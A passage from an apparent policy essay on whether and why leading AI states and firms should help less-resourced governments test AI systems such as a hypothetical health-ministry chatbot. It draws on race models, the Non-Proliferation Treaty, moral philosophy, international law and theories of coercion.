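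States in the model calculate rationally and agree on the odds, but real governments may do neither. The closest experimental evidence is about individuals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they had fallen behind and when their opponent had just chosen it.

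The researchers found those patterns in exploratory analyses after their preregistered hypotheses failed. One failed hypothesis, relevant to risk compensation, was that players with a maximum risk of 60 percent would be more reckless than players with a maximum of 90 percent. They were not, so people may respond less to changes in risk than the model assumes, at least when the risk stays high. But each player's risk was private, and an experiment on shared disasters might turn out differently.

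Safety help can also affect a race by revealing how capable each side is, as joint testing probably would. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses another formal model to show that rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, but drastically reduce safety to win when they discover they are close. On balance, knowing each other's capabilities lowers the risk, except where a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

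Most less-resourced states are not in an AI race. If the health ministry learned how to reduce its chatbot's errors, any risk compensation would most likely mean offering the service in more districts. Whether that was a mistake would depend on what callers would otherwise have done, and many of them may have no other source of medical advice.

### Discoveries in exchange for restraint

A leader might also share knowledge to keep another state out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a leader and a laggard that both do AI research. Research brings immediate benefits and may produce a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage, but some discoveries go wrong and harm both states. The two can strike a bargain in which the laggard stops pursuing the breakthrough and the leader shares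 an older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the agreement, the race resumes.

A deal in which the leader pays the laggard not to race can collapse before it begins. If the leader pays in one lump sum, the laggard can take the money and race anyway. If it pays in instalments, it keeps advancing while the laggard stands still, until the laggard is so far behind that it would no longer race even without payment. The leader then stops paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it plans to resume racing just before that point. The leader can foresee that too and would stop paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, so neither side has a reason to start. Sharing discoveries avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, and that threat gives the leader a lasting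 reason to keep its word.

When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. A laggard that is almost level would rather try to overtake. If it is very far behind, the leader doesn't see it as enough of a threat to share discoveries with it. Neither side needs perfect knowledge of what the other is doing. A laggard that did secret research would have to pay for it and risk more accidents, so it may decide that it is better off accepting free discoveries.

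Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers a more radical kind of sharing among frontier companies. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In an illustrative calculation, three racing companies pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. If every company immediately published its capability findings, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan admits that real publication falls short of this ideal because companies publish late, keep some work private and cannot prevent foreign rivals from reading the rest. A company that slowed down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow only part of the way.

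In these models, leaders have a reason to share with one another and with the states close behind them. The health ministry's country is too far behind for anyone to offer it help in exchange for restraint. A middle power with good engineers and a national AI programme is a likelier partner, though it may also be the recipient a leader most fears strengthening.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

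Stafford and Trager use the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons as their historical case. In the early 1960s President Kennedy warned that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow enormously within a decade; today there are nine. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should ban transferring nuclear weapons technology to states that lacked it. Many of those states, including allies of the two superpowers, objected to a permanent division between countries with and without the bomb, and wanted something in return.

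The superpowers revised their draft, and the UN General Assembly approved the final text in June 1968. Article IV commits all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear work. Article III requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. The treaty offered civil technology to states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, whereas the locks on warheads were meant to prevent accidents with existing weapons.

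Stafford and Trager argue that the history fits their model. Several of the objecting countries could have built a bomb within about ten years, so the superpowers had reason to offer them something. Most were far enough from a weapon to find help with nuclear energy attractive. Swango (2014) rejects this reading because the United States did not consider itself bound to help states that renounced weapons and was willing to help some states outside the treaty. This is a fair objection to the idea that the United States set out to trade technology for restraint, but it is weaker evidence that other governments would have signed without the promise.

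It is also unclear how much the promise of civil nuclear technology discouraged states from seeking weapons. Fuhrmann, who linked civil nuclear help to weapons programmes, also found that states in the treaty were less likely to start one, though this may partly be because states that never wanted a bomb had the least to lose by joining. Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of civil technology persuaded some states to join, especially after India's 1974 nuclear test, when most large suppliers began to make their help depend on membership. According to *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in *Orbis*, most scholars and policymakers want some system to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but they disagree about whether the present one, with its policy of sharing peaceful technology, has done more harm than good.

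The treaty has never relied on sharing alone. The Economist's *Arms race would start a nuclear chain reaction* attributes much of the restraint of its 191 signatories to fear. A state that raced for a bomb would risk sanctions and military strikes. American security guarantees also persuaded some allies that they did not need a weapon. Relations among the nuclear powers have since worsened, and Harvard's Belfer Center describes the treaty as already under stress.

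An AI version would lack some of these supports. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, but permitted and forbidden AI research are harder to tell apart and use the same processors. Civil nuclear technology was also valuable enough to attract governments that had no interest in a bomb. Safety methods alone would probably be a weaker inducement, so leading states and firms would be tempted to offer models or processors too, which would increase the risk of leakage. It is a separate question whether recipients would be free to refuse such an offer.

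### Markets, influence and support for common rules

Dennis and colleagues collect the motives that leaders in AI might have for sharing its benefits with poorer countries, and several of these could also apply to safety help. One motive is commercial, because when a country builds its services on American technology, American companies gain a lasting place in a growing market, often at the expense of Chinese rivals. Chinese companies gain in the same way when a country builds on Chinese technology. Another motive is diplomatic support. American restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China work only if other countries help to enforce them, and both the American and Chinese governments want allies for their own ideas of how to govern AI.

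Leaders may also want other states to adopt common safety standards. A government that hopes to build its own AI industry may stay out of an agreement that would slow it down, or sign and then evade the rules. Dennis and colleagues suggest that access to AI's benefits could be a reward for taking part, and that wider access could strengthen support for the rules that leaders favour. Legitimacy is probably part of the reason, since a standard that three rich countries wrote for everyone may look like protection for their own companies. A government that has had help in testing AI can better judge whether it is.

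These motives are real, but they do not favour safety help over other kinds of help. Free subscriptions or a new data centre may win a contract or a diplomatic ally as easily as a team of safety testers, and they are more visible to voters. A company that wants customers may even prefer a ministry that relies on its tools to one that has learned to compare them with a competitor's. These interests also change with the market and the government in office, so a recipient that depends on the help may lose it at short notice.

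### Harm that stays in the recipient country

Suppose the ministry's chatbot tells a mother that her child's fever can wait until morning, and the child dies. No bank abroad loses money and no rival gains an advantage. By the same calculation as for the payment agent, the leader loses nothing, so it has no reason to spend anything. This would be true even if the chatbot made the same mistake a thousand times and a test costing a few thousand dollars could have caught it. The vendor has something to lose if the errors become known, but a ministry that cannot test the chatbot may never discover them.

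Self-interest could also distort the help that leading states and firms give. If a health helpline's chatbot failed to recognise an unusual cluster of fevers, an epidemic might spread abroad before anyone noticed it, so a prudent leading state or firm would gladly pay for test questions about such clusters. It would need a different reason to pay for questions about pregnancy and doses for children, which probably matter more to most callers.

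## Whether leading states and firms have a moral or legal duty to help

A leading state or firm might have a duty to help a less-resourced state test a ministry's chatbot, even if it gains nothing by helping. Moral philosophers have offered at least four grounds for duties to people abroad: we could easily rescue them, their society needs assistance, we have put them at risk, or nobody else can protect them. Philosophers developed most of these arguments to address famine and poverty, so applying them to AI takes some inference. The arguments also lead to different conclusions about who must help and for how long. International law adds duties to cooperate and to prevent harm, but few of them clearly apply to AI.

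### Rescue

In November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in richer countries were obliged to help them. He compared them to someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning. The passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than a life. For the chatbot, the argument would run:

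1. Suffering and death from lack of medical care are very bad.
2. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
3. A leading institute or company could prevent some deaths by helping to test the chatbot, and would sacrifice nothing morally significant.
4. So it ought to help.

Singer prefers a stronger second premise, under which we must keep giving until giving more would mean sacrificing something comparable to the harm we prevent. The weaker premise is enough for his argument and is easier to accept.

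Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference. He concedes that we may judge a neighbour's needs better than a distant stranger's, but thinks relief workers on the spot can solve that problem. The problem is severe for a tester in London, who cannot tell whether an answer in one of the ministry's four languages would mislead a frightened parent. This gives the institute a reason to pay local clinicians to judge the answers, but does not excuse it from helping.

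A better objection is that a public institute spends taxpayers' money and a company spends its shareholders', and both owe these people more than they owe strangers. This limits how much their managers may give away, but it hardly justifies refusing help that costs almost nothing, just as being paid by one town does not justify a lifeguard in letting a visitor drown.

The third premise is weaker than it looks because safety testing competes with other ways of saving lives. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and has a one in ten chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 50 children. If the ministry acted on the result, the test would save five lives on average. If the same money spent on malaria nets would save 20 children, choosing the test would sacrifice 15 lives, which is morally significant. Singer's principle therefore favours AI safety help only where that help is unusually cheap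 or the donor has little else to offer. A public testing institute may have little else to offer, since it employs testers and probably has no authority to buy nets.

If the full job costs $200,000 and ten institutes could each afford it, each might say that it owes only its fair share, $20,000. Singer considers a similar argument, that nobody need give more than £5 because £5 from everyone would be enough. He replies that this would be true if everyone gave £5, but not everyone will, so anyone who gives more prevents more suffering.

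Testing makes the problem worse, because a tenth of a test may be useless. The $20,000 might pay for translating the questions but leave nothing to pay clinicians to check the answers. An institute that acts alone must then cover the full cost to achieve anything. If $200,000 would still be no significant sacrifice, Singer's principle requires the institute to pay it, even though that is unfair. He adds that people who give later, knowing what others have given, need only make up what is missing. Institutes could make that easier by publishing their plans.

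The rescue duty has no fixed end, because it lasts as long as the donor can prevent serious harm without significant sacrifice, and the ministry's country is one of many facing such harm.

### Assistance

The American philosopher John Rawls proposed a duty that does end. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he held that "well-ordered" peoples must assist "burdened" societies, which lack the resources, skills or political culture to sustain just or decent institutions. Once a society can manage its own affairs in this sense, the duty is over, even if the society is still much poorer than its donors. An argument of this kind for AI safety help would be:

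1. Well-ordered peoples must help a society that cannot yet sustain just or decent institutions.
2. A society cannot sustain such institutions if its public services depend on AI that nobody there can check.
3. Leading states can supply the missing skills.
4. So they must help until the society can check AI for itself.

The second premise is doubtful for most countries. India and Brazil have small AI safety budgets, but they have working courts, parliaments and universities, and Rawls would probably not have called them burdened. A ministry can also decline to buy a chatbot it cannot test. The premise becomes more plausible as governments use AI to decide who receives benefits or whom the police investigate, because officials cannot answer for decisions they have no means of checking.

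Rawls's cut-off suits AI quite well, since a donor would not have to keep the recipient level with the leaders indefinitely. Help could stop once the ministry was able to check each update itself or pay someone independent to do it. Tasioulas (2005), in *Global justice without end?*, agrees that the duty should have a target and a cut-off, but thinks Rawls sets them too low. He would continue assistance until the society respects its members' right to an adequate standard of living, not merely to subsistence. By analogy, a donor would have to stay until callers were getting safe advice, which could take years longer than training the staff.

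Rawls wanted peoples to take responsibility for their own choices. If a recipient government could afford AI testers but built a stadium instead, a donor could fairly expect it to pay part of the cost of testing. Refusing all help would mainly hurt the AI service's callers, who did not choose the stadium.

A more serious difficulty arises when a government would use the help against its own people. Officials who learn to make a model refuse questions about poisons could use the same methods to make it refuse questions about a massacre. Incident reports could reveal which callers asked about abortion. Rawls's duty of assistance does not extend to what he called outlaw states, but people living in them still need safe medical advice. The donor can withhold training methods and still share test questions about fever, which are hard to use against anyone. It can also work with a hospital instead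 of a ministry.

Rawls was writing about relations between peoples, so his argument does not imply that companies have a duty of their own. They would contribute by paying taxes and obeying any laws their governments passed to fulfil the duty he assigns to peoples.

### Imposed risk

According to Pogge (2004), in *"Assisting" the global poor*, it is a serious error to think of what the rich owe the poor mainly as donations and assistance. In his wider work he argues that rich countries uphold economic rules that foreseeably keep other people poor. On this view they are violating a negative duty, the duty not to harm, which most people consider stricter than a duty to help. The corresponding argument about AI does not depend on his account of the world economy:

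1. Those who create a serious risk for others, for their own benefit and without consent, must take reasonable steps to protect them.
2. AI companies create such risks and profit from them, and some governments promote their sales.
3. Many of the people at risk did not consent and cannot protect themselves.
4. So the companies, and to some extent those governments, must take reasonable steps to protect them.

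Almost every activity puts someone at risk, so a lot depends on what counts as reasonable. Drivers endanger one another roughly equally, and nearly everyone gains from the roads. The ministry's callers, by contrast, pose no danger to the engineers of a foreign company. They do gain from the chatbot if it is mostly right, and this affects how much protection is reasonable, because demanding perfect answers would leave them with no advice at all. But that benefit doesn't excuse errors that would be easy to fix, just as a drug company has to warn of side effects even when the drug saves many lives.

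The ministry's consent to the contract is a weak defense for the company, because a buyer that cannot evaluate a product has to rely on what the vendor discloses, and the callers did not sign the contract.

The vendor has the greatest duty here because it chose the model, wrote the instructions and entered the market. The company that made the underlying model should disclose the weaknesses it knows about and pass on warnings it receives from elsewhere. If it knows that the model often miscalculates children's doses in certain languages and doesn't disclose this, it contributes to the harm. The developer in São Paulo takes on some of this duty when she changes a model, even though she is not rich.

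This argument creates the strictest duties of the four, but they apply to fewer donors. A foreign institute that never built, sold or promoted the chatbot owes the ministry nothing under this argument, even if the institute has a large budget. An accident with a frontier model could endanger people everywhere, including those whose governments use no AI, so the maker's duty extends to all of them. But the maker would protect them mainly by making its own model safer, and only occasionally by sending testers abroad.

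The duty lasts as long as the risk does. A company can end it by withdrawing the product or reducing the danger to a reasonable level, but it is still responsible for harm already done, and each update can bring the duty back. Each party's share should depend on how much it contributed to the risk, which is hard to establish when a model maker, a vendor and a ministry have all altered the same system. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that questions of compensation and responsibility for AI harm across borders remain underdeveloped.

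### Capacity

Theories of global justice often assume that states are the main agents of justice and that everyone else contributes by following their just rules. O'Neill, in *Agents of Justice*, points out that this picture runs into trouble when a state is weak. A vendor may truthfully tell the ministry that it complies with every local rule on AI, but that means little if there are none. O'Neill's concern with what other agents can then contribute suggests this argument:

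1. People's rights to health and safety are worth little unless someone is able to protect them.
2. Where their state cannot, others who can do so acquire part of the duty.
3. AI companies and foreign institutes can test the chatbot, and the ministry cannot.
4. So they have part of the duty to test it, until the state can take over.

Ability alone would give too many organizations a duty to help, since dozens of companies and university departments could test a chatbot. The vendor and the model maker are the obvious candidates because they already operate in the country, but they have duties anyway because they created the risk. The capacity argument adds a duty when a company can prevent harm it did not cause. For example, callers in one district might begin to describe the same symptoms after taking a contaminated medicine. If the vendor can see the pattern in its logs and no public agency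 is looking, it ought to warn someone, even though its chatbot did not cause the poisoning.

A company that takes over a state's work also gains power that no one in the country gave it. If the vendor of a national health line decided how safe the line must be, it would be setting the standard for judging its own product. It would fulfil its duty better by paying for an independent tester and giving the ministry all the test questions and results.

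The state is not at fault for failing to do what it cannot yet do, but it still owes it to its citizens to try to become able. When it succeeds, the companies' substitute duty ends. If the state is able to act but prefers not to, the second premise no longer applies, and the case for helping its people must rest on one of the other arguments.

### Free methods and borrowed staff

An institute that already has a good set of questions about children's doses could publish it in an afternoon. If an institute with 25 staff lent two testers to the ministry for six months, it would give up 8 percent of its people for that time. Doing the same at once for all of the roughly 25 low-income countries would take 50 testers, twice as many people as it has. Each leader can therefore have a full duty to publish, but a duty to lend staff has to be limited or shared among leaders.

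Companies can object that they paid for their methods and own them. A company that publishes a safety test can still use it, so the objection is about losing an advantage over competitors and the incentive to develop the next test. A company could protect most of both by charging rich customers and letting poor ministries use the test free. The objection is weakest when the test detects dangers in the company's own product, and strongest when the method would also make a competitor's model more capable or when publication would spoil the test questions.

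| Argument | Who has the duty | A method that costs almost nothing to share | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Anyone who can prevent serious harm cheaply | Must share it, unless sharing would do serious harm | Must give until the sacrifice becomes significant, if nothing else would do more good |
| Assistance | Well-ordered states | Must share it with burdened societies | Must give until the society can check AI itself |
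| Imposed risk | Those who create the risk and profit from it | Must share it if it reduces that risk | Must spend what reasonable protection requires, while the risk lasts |
| Capacity | Capable agents with some connection to the country | Must share it where the state has no equivalent | Must do part of the work until the state can take over |

The case for sharing cheap methods is strong because it doesn't depend on any single one of these arguments. The case for committing money and staff is strongest for the vendor and the model maker. For a foreign institute with no part in the chatbot, it rests largely on the duty to rescue and the capacity to help, which don't settle how much the institute should do.

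### Cooperation under the Covenant

A state has a legal duty to help only if a treaty or other source of law binds it. The 1966 International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights binds only the states that have ratified it, which include China and Britain. The United States, home to many leading AI companies, signed the treaty but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind it.

Article 2 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits the parties to cooperate internationally towards fulfilling the rights in the treaty, including the rights to health and to the benefits of scientific progress. Article 15(4) is weaker, since the parties only "recognize the benefits" of scientific cooperation. The UN expert committee that monitors the treaty argued in a 2020 comment that Article 15(4) reinforces the general duty to cooperate in Article 2. The committee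 also listed AI among the technologies that need more international cooperation and global regulation.

The Committee mostly uses the word "should" when describing what rich states have to do. They should fund scientific education, research and training in developing countries, give those countries affordable access to research results, and counter the effects of brain drain. Brain drain would matter to the ministry if a leading laboratory hired away the two testers it had just trained. The Committee's comments carry weight as interpretations, but they do not bind states as the treaty does. Achermann and Besson, in *International cooperation under the human right to science*, ask what these duties are and who has them. Those questions matter to the ministry because a general duty to cooperate does not settle which of many rich states must send a tester.

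The Committee is firmer about companies, saying that parties are obliged to regulate the multinational companies they control so that those companies exercise due diligence abroad, and that victims should have a remedy. But it is unclear how far human rights treaties apply outside a state's territory. *Caution and Silence*, an article on the International Court of Justice's climate opinion, notes that the Court left this to the jurisdiction clause of each treaty.

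The Committee accepts that patents and similar rights encourage research, but it regards intellectual property as a social product with a social function. It concludes that states have a duty to prevent unreasonably high costs for essential medicines, seeds and learning materials from undermining people's rights. Extending this duty to a test suite for a medical chatbot would be an inference, since the Committee's list does not include one.

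### Preventing harm across borders

Customary international law, which grows out of practice that states accept as legally required, can bind a state without a treaty. In the Trail Smelter case (1941), about fumes that drifted from a Canadian smelter into the United States, the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, draws two conditions from the Corfu judgment: the state must know of the potential harm, and it must have a real chance of preventing or reducing that harm through reasonable action.

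The Court's climate opinion of July 2025 developed this duty for the environment. The judges found that customary international law requires every state to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate in protecting the environment. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it but does not have to succeed. Rich states must do more than poor ones, and a state that lacks the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it may not be at fault for failing to take preventive measures. Advisory opinions do not bind states, although the rules they interpret may.

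In the ICJ's climate opinion, the specific obligations on finance, technology transfer and capacity building come from the Paris Agreement. States are otherwise free to choose how they cooperate, provided they act in good faith and with due diligence. This is narrower than the account in Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), which includes technology transfer in a mandatory duty to cooperate that applies to all states under customary law.

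Even the obligations in the Paris Agreement vary in strength. Developed countries must provide money, and all parties must strengthen cooperation on technology. The provisions on capacity building largely encourage help rather than require it, and the firmest duties the Court identified there are to report such help regularly and to improve it through suitable institutions. States have made no comparable treaty promise to pay for AI safety in poorer countries.

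Advocates of sharing could better rely on another passage, in which the judges say that states need to pursue technical cooperation and knowledge-sharing as part of due diligence on climate change. This is close to a customary duty to share safety knowledge. But it rests on a well-established danger to an atmosphere that all states share, whereas AI risks are more varied and less certain. The Court also declined to treat the "polluter pays" principle as applicable law between states, so the moral claim that those who create a hazard should pay for protection has no general counterpart in that law, even for pollution.

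Extending these rules to AI is an inference, and experience with cyberattacks suggests that states would resist it. In *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Cyber Operations* (Lieber Institute, 2026), law professor Eric Talbot Jensen warns that applying the Court's demanding version of due diligence to computer networks would greatly expand states' duties. He cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, in which legal experts recognised a much more limited duty for cyberspace. That duty applies only when a state knows about a serious harm, and it does not require the state to monitor its networks. In 2015, UN government experts adopted only a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts.

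The law may become clearer. The International Law Commission, a UN body that helps to codify international law, took up due diligence as a general topic in 2025. In a lecture for the LCIL International Law Centre Podcast, its rapporteur, Penelope Ridings, discusses whether the Court has opened the door to a general duty not to harm other states. The content of the duty remains unclear even for climate change, as Mayer observes in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*.

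Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* contends that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care over AI agents that companies develop or deploy in their territory. The qualifier is warranted because the old cases fit some AI harms better than others. They fit the earlier example of the payment agent fairly well, since its failure would spread to another country's banks without that country's consent, like the fumes from the smelter. They fit the chatbot badly because the ministry chose to buy it. A duty to prevent harm abroad also mainly requires a state to control what happens at home, which may not involve training anyone else.

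In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) combine the right to life with the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a serious or irreversible threat. They conclude that states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction, and that precaution would also require them to cooperate. One precedent they cite is a 2001 order by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in a dispute over the MOX Plant, a British nuclear fuel facility. The tribunal held that "prudence and caution" required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks.

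That order shows that a court can require states to share safety information, but it was provisional and addressed only two neighbours and a single plant. A duty to help every less-resourced state would go far beyond it. Druzin and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact meaning of the precautionary principle is unclear. Their argument concerns extinction, so it would not establish a duty to check advice about fever.

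### What the Guiding Principles ask of companies

International human rights law generally binds states, not companies. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a non-binding standard the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, ask companies to avoid causing or contributing to human rights harm, and to try to prevent harm directly linked to their products through their business relationships. A company does this through due diligence, which means looking for possible harm, acting on what it finds, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it.

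Like the duty in O'Neill's argument, this responsibility applies even where the local state is unable or unwilling to protect people's rights, but it demands less. The vendor should test the chatbot in all four languages before the launch and fix any problems it finds. The model maker, which is linked to any harm through the vendor, should use its influence, for example by making such tests a condition of the licence. Another AI company with equal expertise but no connection to the chatbot has no responsibility for it under the Principles, though some companies have pledged to help others anyway.

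Applying the Principles to AI takes less inference than applying the law on cross-border harm. In 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights explained how the Principles cover states and businesses that buy and use AI without developing it. At the AI summit in India in 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, released guidance for companies that develop or use AI. AusNCP, the Australian office that promotes the OECD's standards for business, describes the guidance in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* as a framework for managing risks across countries with different laws. This guidance is voluntary too, and although a national law could make such due diligence compulsory, it would bind only companies under that country's jurisdiction.

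The Working Group's explanation also applies to the ministry as a public buyer of AI. Under the Principles, states have their own duty to protect human rights, which they keep when they contract out a service. The ministry should therefore ask the vendor for evidence that the chatbot is safe in the languages its callers speak, even though the ministry cannot yet produce that evidence itself.

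## When an offer of help becomes coercion

Most institutes and companies that help the health ministry test its chatbot will want something in return, which may be adoption of their safety standard or the next contract. A conditional offer is one in which the donor provides a benefit only if the recipient does something in return. Attaching a condition does not by itself make an offer coercive. Most trade and much aid is conditional, as when a shop charges its customers.

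Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening to leave them worse off than they would be in some baseline situation. Philosophers broadly agree on this definition, but they disagree about which baseline to use and whether an offer can ever coerce.

### Threats, offers and baselines

Most of the modern debate starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose a foreign government pays for the ministry's vaccines and does not want it to buy a chatbot from a rival country. Nozick's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises them, imply that the donor coerces the ministry if and only if:

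1. The donor aims to keep the ministry from buying the chatbot.
2. The donor tells the ministry that buying it will have a consequence, such as the end of the vaccine money, that makes buying worse than not buying.
3. The ministry finds this credible.
4. The ministry does not buy the chatbot.
5. Part of its reason is to make it less likely that the donor will stop the money.

On this account, a threat that fails is only attempted coercion. Other philosophers count the attempt itself as coercion. Their definition is more useful to a donor deciding what it may propose, because the donor cannot know beforehand whether the ministry will give in.

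Ordinary sales have the same structure as threats. "Your money or your life" could be a robber's demand or a drug company's price. For Nozick, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than the baseline, and an offer if it would not. A robber's victim who keeps her money gets hurt, and normally she would have kept it and been unhurt, so the robber is making a threat. If an institute will test the chatbot only for a ministry that adopts its standard, a ministry that refuses goes without tests, as it did before, so the institute is making an offer.

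Some proposals combine an offer with a threat. A donor might promise to double a health ministry's vaccine funding if the ministry drops a rival chatbot, and to end it if the ministry refuses. Philosophers call this a throffer, and it counts as a threat because refusing would leave the ministry worse off than before.

The comparison becomes harder when what normally happens differs from what ought to happen. In an example from Nozick, a slave owner beats a man every day and one day proposes to spare him if he performs some task. The proposal is an offer when compared with the beating the man expects, but a threat when compared with what morality requires, which is that nobody beats or owns him.

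Whether a proposal is an offer or a threat can also depend on the baseline used to judge it. Suppose a vendor knows that its chatbot miscalculates children's doses, has never told any customer, and proposes to explain the fault to a ministry if it signs for five more years. Judged against the vendor's past behaviour, this is an offer, since the ministry would otherwise have learned nothing. But a company that profits from a risk ought to disclose it, and judged against that duty, the vendor is threatening to withhold information it owes the ministry.

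When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, which in both examples is the moral one. But the recipient's preference cannot be the test in every case. A worker would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, but an employer who threatens to dismiss him for never turning up is hardly coercing him.

### Wertheimer's two-part test

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book *Coercion* is the leading defence of the moral baseline. Wertheimer argues that a proposal is coercive only if the proposer threatens to make the recipient worse off than it ought to be, usually by violating its rights, and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in.

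Whether the vendor with the hidden fault has coerced the ministry depends on the ministry's alternatives. If the ministry can postpone the launch or pay a laboratory to find the fault, the vendor has behaved badly but hasn't coerced anyone. If the chatbot is already taking 10,000 calls a day and no one else can find the fault in time, the vendor has coerced the ministry into signing.

What is reasonable also depends on what the victim would have to do. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that someone threatened with the loss of an arm may be entitled to damage a car, but a threat to trample your flowers does not entitle you to kill. Similarly, a minister might reasonably sign an overpriced contract to protect callers from wrong doses, but she could not reasonably hand over their medical records to keep a discount.

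We cannot apply the test until we know what leaders owe. An institute that says it will share its test questions only if the ministry adopts the institute's standard is making a threat if it has a duty to share them, and an offer if it does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer allows for different baselines depending on what a claim of coercion is meant to settle, but donor and recipient can still disagree about which baseline applies.

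*Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) objects to moral accounts of coercion, which hold that an act must be wrong to be coercive. People argue about whether low-wage employers coerce their workers because they think coercion would count against the employers. If we first had to show that the employers were acting wrongly, calling them coercive would add nothing. Moral accounts also have trouble with a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot". The officer seems to coerce the gunman and may be right to do so. Whether a state is coercing another over AI safety is a separate question from whether it may ever be right to do so.

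### Whether an offer can coerce

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. The millionaire did not make the child ill, and his proposal gives the mother an option she lacked. Feinberg still calls it coercive because she must either comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence, and he gives that pressure more weight than where it came from.

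Zimmerman also believes that offers can coerce, but only if the proposer actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation that the recipient would strongly prefer. In his example, two factories on an island offer equally bad jobs. The owner of one kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and then offers him work. The other owner finds him there and makes the same offer. Both exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him.

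The stakes must also be high enough. In Zimmerman's formula, a proposal coerces only if

*u*(comply and avoid the consequence) − *u*(refuse and suffer it) ≥ *n*,

where *u* is how good each outcome is for the recipient and *n* is a threshold. Suppose complying would cost the ministry $50,000. If refusing would cost it $2 million in lost aid, the difference is $1.95 million, which is probably above any sensible threshold for a poor ministry. If refusing would cost it $60,000, the difference is only $10,000, and the ministry has merely received an unattractive proposal. Zimmerman admits that nobody can say exactly where the threshold lies.

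Feinberg's account captures how trapped a desperate recipient feels, but it also counts some generous offers as coercive. During an epidemic, an institute might offer a ministry free testing on the sole condition that the ministry publish the results. The ministry could not responsibly refuse, yet it gives up almost nothing and the institute gains almost nothing. Joan McGregor's account does not count this offer as coercive. She finds coercion where the weaker party depends on the stronger, the stronger party can influence whether the weaker suffers some serious harm, and the stronger party takes advantage of that power. On her account, the millionaire's offer is coercive and the institute's is not, because only the millionaire takes advantage of the recipient's dependence.

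Zimmerman's condition is easier to check than a feeling of pressure, because it concerns what the donor did. A cloud company might be the only one in the ministry's country because nobody else wanted to invest there. If it charges a very high price for testing time, it exploits the ministry. If it had instead driven out a cheaper rival in order to charge that price, it would also be coercing the ministry.

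### Exploitation, inducement, persuasion and domination

Exploitation is taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position. For example, the only testing firm with speakers of all four local languages might charge the ministry ten times what the tests cost to run. A fair price would end the exploitation. On Zimmerman's account, the firm is not coercing the ministry, because the ministry is still better off buying the tests than going without, and the firm did nothing to keep competitors away.

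The idea of undue inducement comes from research ethics, where the usual worry is that large payments will lead poor people to join risky medical trials against their better judgement. A donor might similarly offer a ministry $20 million for hospitals if it launches its chatbot nationwide next month. Nobody has threatened the ministry, but its officials may stop asking whether the chatbot is ready. Asking the donor for more money would increase that risk. It would help if the hospital money did not depend on the launch date.

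Persuasion changes someone's mind by giving reasons. An institute could show officials 50 dangerous answers the chatbot gave about fever, leading them to postpone its launch. The officials might feel they have no choice, but the danger comes from the chatbot, and the institute has not added a penalty of its own.

Domination means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit developed the idea. In a familiar example, a slave is unfree even though his kind master never interferes. Similarly, a foreign company that can switch off a ministry's chatbot at any moment might never threaten to do so. If officials still avoid criticising the company in public, it dominates them without having coerced them.

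### The rule against intervention

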